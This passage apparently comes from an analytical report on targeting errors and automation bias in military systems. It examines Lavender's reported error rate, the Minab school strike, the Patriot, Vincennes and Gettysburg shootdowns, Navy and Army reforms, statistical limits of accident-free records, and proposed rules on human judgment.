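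The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Later newspaper reporting also cast doubt on the short review times.

The accounts may partly describe different steps. An officer might take 20 seconds to confirm a strike on someone whom other analysts had investigated at length. Practice may also have varied between units or changed during the war. The size of the list does not show how long the reviews took. Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer review in less than two weeks. Logs of who opened each file, and for how long, would show what happened.

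The reported error rate of 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so the positive predictive value was 90%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so the false alarm rate among people who were not militants would be only about 0.2%. The mistakes therefore look common by the first measure and rare by the second, as the Patriot's did in 2003.

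No one outside the military knows how the staff decided which labels were correct. If they used the same phone records or intercepts as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as correct. The officers also said the definition of a militant was sometimes broader, so an error rate measured under one definition may not apply under another. The published accounts give no comparable figure for Gospel.

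### Data that would measure error and bias

The White House said in April that all of the more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran were legitimate. Minab is the best-documented exception, and journalists have reported the destruction of other civilian buildings. Counting Minab as the only error gives a rate below 0.01%, but this assumes that every strike nobody has investigated was correct. Outsiders know roughly how many strikes there were, but not how many used Maven's suggestions, how many suggestions people rejected, or how many targets matched their description in the record.

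Counts of civilian deaths do not measure how often targets are misidentified, because a strike can kill civilians even when the target is identified correctly. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged those deaths, from two attacks in Yemen in 2025. No one can tell from the number alone whether anyone misidentified a target or whether software had suggested it.

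Measuring errors and automation bias would take other records.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| **How often does the software mislabel objects?** | Its labels for a random sample of objects, checked against independent evidence, with the software version, terrain and weather |
| **What does it miss?** | Searches by other means of areas where it marked nothing |
| **How many target records are stale?** | The age of each record, and new images of a random sample of sites |
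| **Do reviewers catch mistakes?** | Every nomination, approved or rejected, with the time spent on it and the reasons given |
| **Does the software's advice change their judgment?** | Decisions on the same cases by reviewers who see the advice and reviewers who do not |

If reviewers approved 99% of Maven's nominations, that rate alone would not show whether they were approving without looking or the nominations were very good. To find out, a military could slip training cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' work, at a stage where no strike could follow, and count how many mistakes they caught.

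If inspectors checked a random sample of just 300 target records against new images and found none wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records on the list were wrong. A military could publish that result without naming any sites. The sample would have to include targets not yet struck, since bombing may destroy the evidence of what a building was.

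## Changes made after accidents and whether they reduced harm

After the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootdowns, the US armed forces changed displays, software, training and the rules on who could fire. None of these changes has been shown to reduce mistaken attacks over a comparable amount of combat, which would be the most convincing evidence of success. Simulators and field tests, where observers can watch crews make errors, provide weaker evidence. Some changes have only the support of the experts who proposed them or the officials who ordered them.

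| Change | Fault addressed | Best evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Navy decision display, 1990s** | Officers misread or misremembered tracks | Better performance in a simulator, but no count of mistaken attacks |
| **Navy team training, 1990s** | Crew members did not correct one another | Higher ratings from observers in a simulator |
| **Outside approval of Patriot launches, 2003** | Crews fired on false tracks | None, because no launches followed |
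| **New Patriot software and command post, 2006** | Wrong classifications and isolated crews | A field test in which the errors recurred |
| **Revised Patriot crew training** | Unquestioning trust in the system | Expert judgment |
| **Mode 5 IFF** | Unreliable replies in the older Mode 4 | Technical argument |
| **Repairs and retraining after the *Gettysburg*** | Lost IFF replies and poor teamwork | Officials' assurances |

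### The Navy's new display

The US Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) because investigators thought stress might have contributed to the *Vincennes* shootdown. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the program's main piece of equipment, a display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons.

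Researchers first put experienced officers through simulated missions on existing equipment. The officers made mistakes much like those on the *Vincennes*. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's past actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat despite later information, or judged a track by old intelligence. These results cannot settle what happened in 1988, but they make both the track number hypothesis and a simple memory slip more believable, because skilled officers made both errors even outside combat.

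The researchers also found that officers assessed a situation by matching what they saw to a pattern they knew in 87% of cases, and by constructing a story to explain it in 12%. The designers therefore concentrated on presenting the ship's existing data so that patterns were easy to see, and left the decisions to the officers.

One panel plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed the track's path whenever an officer selected it. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, which the engineer Matt Jaffe had wanted Aegis to show in the 1970s. Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, along with the assumptions behind that judgment, such as that the aircraft was armed. Officers convinced that an F-14 was attacking them would have had the contrary evidence on the same screen.

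Eight expert teams tried an earlier version of the display, which lacked a built-in map. Each team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with the display beside its usual equipment and two without it. The missions involved many aircraft in a short time, and the intentions of a significant number were unclear.

Teams with the display identified more of the important contacts early and midway through a mission. By the end, teams without it did about as well, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the display were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. Both improvements were statistically significant.

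Neither result shows that the display would prevent another *Vincennes*. Both measure how well teams responded to real threats, and a team that became more inclined to see any aircraft as a threat would improve on both. The published results do not include how often teams took defensive action against harmless aircraft, which would be needed to rule this out. Teams with the display did not issue more warnings or point their missile radars at more tracks, as they probably would have if they had become more inclined to see threats. But several of the experts consulted doubted that these actions were a good measure in missions of this kind.

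Officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft. The trial could not test this judgment because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to measure each panel's effect separately.

With the display, the teams also exchanged fewer messages about sensor data and had less need to ask one another about a track's speed, altitude or identity. Wrong altitudes spread by voice on the *Vincennes*, so saying fewer numbers aloud would reduce the chances of mishearing or misremembering one. It could also make colleagues less likely to overhear a mistake and object.

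### Training crews to correct one another

The program's other main product was team training. In one experiment, observers rated teams of officers at two Navy schools on a seven-point scale. Some teams learned to watch for overloaded colleagues and offer help, and their average rating rose from 3.56 to 4.28. Untrained teams hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.58. A third group received the same training and also heard regular summaries of the situation from the tactical action officer. Its average rose from 4.69 to 5.52, a similar gain from a higher starting point.

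The ratings were subjective, and different observers judged the teams at the two schools. The summaries also carry the risk that, when a senior officer announces that an F-14 is attacking, a junior sailor with contrary evidence will keep quiet. Crews therefore need to learn to speak up when they disagree with a summary.

By 1999 the TADMUS program had developed about 12½ hours of courses. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a version that takes 5½ hours. The researchers had identified 77 learning objectives, 11 of them about managing stress. They gave decision-making and teamwork priority over stress management, even though the Navy had set up the program to study stress.

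In the shortened course, officers first learn the principles from a computer and a video, then fight a simulated battle as a team of six. An instructor replays the battle on the new display, pausing at the crucial moments, and the team members discuss it and identify their own mistakes. After a second battle, the trainee captain leads the discussion so that the team learns to correct itself without an instructor.

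The rules created one of the situations that the trainees often mishandled. Before warning an approaching aircraft, a crew had to confirm that it had left its own country's airspace. In narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft might be close enough to attack by then. Practice can help prepare a crew for this, but only changing the rule or the ship's position would give them more time.

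The final experiment was to compare eight teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. This can show whether the combination works, but not which part is responsible. Johnston and colleagues also wrote that it had been hard to get observers to agree on how well a team had made its decisions. If observers disagree, the scores may not show a real improvement.

Twenty-five years later, investigators blamed the *Gettysburg* shootdown partly on a lack of "forceful backup", which this training was meant to instil. The simulator results may have been sound and the habit may have faded without practice, or the method may work less well in combat. To find out which, the Navy would need to compare the training its crews had received with how readily they spoke up.

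### Who may fire a Patriot

The Army's first remedy in 2003, keeping launchers on standby, failed within days. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorized the launch.

The change addressed a real weakness by bringing in someone outside the battery who could see more of the airspace. But Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, and he thinks the rule effectively took the Patriot out of use. The rule prevented further mistaken launches by preventing nearly all launches, and no battery launched again during the invasion. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles arrived. If Iraq had fired another, the batteries might have failed to intercept it.

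The Air Force still held this authority in 2017. An extra approval helps only if the person giving it knows something the crew does not. Kahn and colleagues write in a 2024 paper for CSET, a Georgetown research centre, that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Those operators could have refused but saw no reason to.

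### The Patriot's new software and its test

In 2004 the Army's air defence commander ordered a study that became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley and his colleagues spent a summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. They recommended redesigning the system so that soldiers made the real decisions, and giving the crews more expertise. A month later the Defense Science Board recommended much the same, including training exercises with "unbriefed surprises".

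The Army developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. It also tested a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the control room of an Aegis ship. If the trial succeeded, the center's larger team would decide whether to fire, instead of two people in a van and a small control centre. The new team had to prove that it understood the situation better and could decide fast enough.

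Soldiers completed their training for the 2006 operational test without reaching the required level of skill. Hawley reports that during the test, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were "still all-too-frequent". He gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell from his account whether errors were less common than with the old software.

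The test is still more informative than an expert's opinion, because either result was possible. Hawley's team had recommended rethinking the operators' role, so reporting that the errors continued did little to help the project. The result is less useful for judging the software, because poorly trained soldiers might have made the same mistakes with a much better system, and the test had no well-trained group for comparison.

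Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for, but the request for conditional approval to release it left out most of the problems with training and human performance. Hawley traces this partly to how the Army organized its tests. The Army classed soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from system performance, and testers thought questionnaires could largely cover it, although soldiers who do not understand a new function cannot report what they failed to do with it.

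### What Hawley thought had lapsed by 2017

Ten years later, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the Patriot could be wrong, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. Trainees now practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the system's classification of a track. The Army had also increased oversight of the decision to fire.

Other reforms had stalled. Courses had not become substantially longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of software upgrades, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised.

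That pattern suggests that some crews had learned to recognize particular false tracks without learning to diagnose unfamiliar ones. A battalion that rehearses the Tornado shootdown every year may handle a descending aircraft with no IFF response very well, yet still fire at a false track produced by interference. A fair test of training therefore has to include errors the crews have never seen. Hawley's assessment is one expert's judgment and is nearly ten years old, so it does not establish how good Patriot crews are today.

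### Mode 5 and the *Gettysburg* repairs

US forces have also replaced the IFF mode that performed poorly in 2003. Its successor, Mode 5, makes a valid reply harder to imitate, but better equipment can increase the danger to a friendly aircraft whose reply is not received.

Suppose a ship detects 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles. If the ship loses 10% of friendly replies, 100 friendly aircraft will appear silent, so a silent contact has only a 9% chance of being a missile. A sensible crew would look for other evidence. If the ship loses 0.1% of replies, only one friendly aircraft will appear silent, but a silent contact has a 91% chance of being a missile, and the crew may fire. Losing fewer replies therefore leaves far fewer friendly aircraft dependent on the crew's judgment, but gives the crew a stronger reason to fire at a silent one.

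The *Gettysburg*'s Mode 5 system did not prevent the shootdown. According to TWZ, sailors told investigators that Mode 5 replies sometimes failed to appear on their displays, that old replies stayed on the screen, and that the system did not always match replies to the radar picture shared between ships. These faults arise after the ship receives the signal, so a better signal between aircraft and ship cannot correct them.

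The Navy's accounts of the incident emphasize different causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to poor teamwork and too little training together, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. But the officials who told reporters about the fleet-wide IFF fault and the spending on Aegis said those repairs were still in progress.

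The same officials listed 15 training initiatives but gave no measure of whether the repairs or the training had reduced errors. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the admiral who oversaw the investigation wanted dozens of Navy units to receive the report so they could change their practices. Many of the report's conclusions are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check whether the 15 initiatives address the faults. The investigators also found that aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another such incident.

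The Navy could test the software repair fairly directly by flying friendly aircraft past repaired ships and counting lost replies. The harder problem is that the crew did not know IFF was failing. Showing IFF's current reliability on the display, as in the Canadian rifle experiments, would address that if the ship could detect its own lost replies. The Navy could then run exercises in which instructors secretly disable IFF and count how many crews notice before firing.

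### Army and Navy habits compared

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis to show how organizations shape their operators' trust. They argue that the Army preferred to let the machine make decisions, while the Navy preferred to leave them to people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and a 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty.

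The comparison appeared in November 2024, a month before the *Gettysburg* fired on two American jets. Investigators found that the crew wrongly believed IFF and Link 16 were working, although that crew should have been well protected if the Navy's habits kept crews from trusting equipment too much. The ship's control room had many people, but those on watch did not know about the critical fault, and a general warning that equipment can fail is a poor substitute for a report of a current failure.

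The training manual is weaker evidence of a preference for human judgment than it first appears, because people who make every decision themselves can still apply a fixed rule without thinking. It told sailors who were short of time to treat an aircraft as an enemy if it did not reply correctly. It also urged them to train "until actions become almost second nature", which resembles the rote drills that the Army's inquiry criticized after the Patriot shootdowns.

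One shootdown does not refute a comparison of general tendencies. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry risks and that organizations should review their policies whenever a system changes. The case of the *Gettysburg*, which had recently modernized equipment and undisclosed software faults, supports that advice better than it supports the general descriptions of each service.

The accident record does not show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles with a few people in a van, while Aegis crews mostly face slower threats with a larger team. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each system tracked in combat, or how often each crew came close to firing on one. The closest thing to an experiment is the Army's 2006 test, which gave Patriot units a Navy-style command post, but attacks on friendly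 aircraft still occurred.

### Why quiet years prove little

When years pass without another shootdown, a reform may appear to have worked. A short calculation shows how little such a record proves. Suppose each exposure, such as one friendly flight past a battery, has the same small probability p of ending in a mistaken attack. If exposures are independent, the chance of no accidents in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest value of p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies:

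(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate after n clean exposures is therefore about 3/n. The sample of 300 target records comes from this rule, since 3/300 is 1%.

In 2003 Patriot units shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. If the same war were fought again after the crew reforms, and the units shot down no friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, the upper bound on the shootdown rate would be 3 in 41,000, or about one in 13,700, which is higher than the 2003 rate. Even if the reforms had changed nothing, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of a clean record. Showing that the rate had fallen below one in 20,500 would take 61,500 clean sorties, or about 45 days at the same intensity, and showing that it had halved would take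 90 days. A proper comparison would require still more, because the 2003 rate is based on only two accidents.

The exposures must also be comparable. Thousands of friendly aircraft flew near Patriot batteries after the Air Force withdrew the crews' authority to fire, and none was shot down. That record looks impressive if each flight counts as an exposure, but there were no launches, so it doesn't show whether crews had become better at judging tracks.

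Peacetime causes the same difficulty. Airliners keep to their schedules, commanders do not expect an attack, and crews are seldom ready to fire, so a ship can pass friendly aircraft for years without facing the combination of danger and hurry that leads to a shootdown. The *Vincennes* is the only lethal Aegis failure that Kahn and colleagues name, and more than 36 years separate it from the *Gettysburg*. Most of those years were far less dangerous than a night in the Red Sea, but even if they had all been equally dangerous, they would have been compatible with a rate of one accident every 12 years.

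Reforms also tend to follow bad luck. Two shootdowns in ten days are likely to be followed by a quieter period even if no one changes anything, because such clusters are rare. When accidents share a cause, the exposures are not independent, so two jets approaching a ship whose IFF has failed are closer to one test of the crew than to two.

More than 30 US warships took part in the recent fighting, and one is publicly known to have shot down an American jet. If each ship's deployment counts as one exposure, the Navy would need about 90 comparable deployments without an accident to show that its repairs had brought the rate below one in 30. It can learn much sooner from exercises. If 300 varied tests with lost IFF replies produced no mistaken shot, the rate under those conditions would be below about 1%, although crews might be less frightened by a simulated threat and so make fewer mistakes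 than in combat.

### Rechecking old targets

The mistake behind the Minab school strike lasted for years, whereas a shootdown can happen within minutes. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, having teams advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it. It argued that if old information led to the strike, those safeguards had failed.

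Rechecking targets on a fixed schedule would take little work compared with the harm such a mistake can cause. If 1% of listed sites change their use each year and analysts recheck every site once every two years, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about ten outdated labels at any time, compared with about 96 after ten years without a check. For a list of 13,000 targets, the number US forces struck in the first 38 days in Iran, that schedule would require 6,500 checks a year. At half an hour each, two full-time analysts could do most of the work, although someone would also have to collect the images.

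Rechecking works only if the result reaches the people who choose targets. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached them. A useful rule would bar anyone from approving a target whose record had expired, instead of relying on staff to notice a warning. Commanders could still override the rule in an emergency, but they would have to sign the decision.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. Under the plan, it set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the commands that plan and carry out strikes. These specialists can look for civilians near a target while others concentrate on the enemy. In 2025 the Pentagon's new leadership moved to close the central offices. The unpublished Minab investigation could show how many of the specialists were still at work when the war with Iran began in 2026, and whether any of them reviewed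 the school.

The offices' effect on civilian deaths is hard to measure, for the same reasons that Maven's effect in Somalia was. A better measure would be how many proposed targets the specialists stopped or changed, and how many of those later proved to be civilian.

### Rules that require human judgment

The 2023 edition of US Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear information on the system's status, and realistic testing. But it does not set a minimum time for deciding or require a person to approve every shot, and a missile crew and a strike planner can interpret "appropriate" differently. The update ordered in June 2026 was an opportunity to make the directive more specific.

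An older rule suggests that such general language can require little in practice. For about 20 years, US air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley wrote in 2017 that nobody had ever clearly defined the phrase. He found that officials could consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

The draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons addresses automation bias directly, but a commitment to reduce the bias is hard to enforce without a way to measure it. A government could add a lecture on automation bias to its training course and say it had solved the problem. A stronger commitment would be to give crews wrong advice in tests and publish how often they follow it.

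In April 2026 the American advocacy group ARI urged Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Its evidence includes a study of how quickly drivers of automated cars can take in the traffic around them.

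Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road, a missile crew has to rely on symbols that may be wrong. Five more seconds might have been enough for the Patriot crew to open the display page with the Tornado's speed, if they had thought to look, but not to contact another unit. The *Gettysburg* investigators found that people had enough time and still failed to prevent the shootdown. ARI acknowledges that, besides time, operators need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

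The proposal would also allow commanders to waive the delay and would exempt defensive systems that cannot wait. A Patriot facing a ballistic missile would probably qualify, so the law might not apply to the kind of accident that ARI uses as its main example. Without the exemption, however, the delay could let a missile through. The group's other proposal would avoid this problem by requiring developers to document a system's known failures before they receive a contract. That could help a crew like the *Gettysburg*'s, provided that someone updated the document with every software change and gave it to the people on watch.

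None of these rules guarantees operators enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse. Air Force approval of Patriot launches provides authority and a wider view, but often not enough time. The five-second rule provides a little time but no new information. The directive requires equipment that operators can understand, but a display can be understandable and still be wrong. The directive also does not protect operators who hold fire and turn out to be wrong.

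That protection matters because operators who refuse to fire put themselves at risk. The Patriot officers who reportedly did not fire on the other F/A-18 on the night of the 2003 shootdown had orders to launch.
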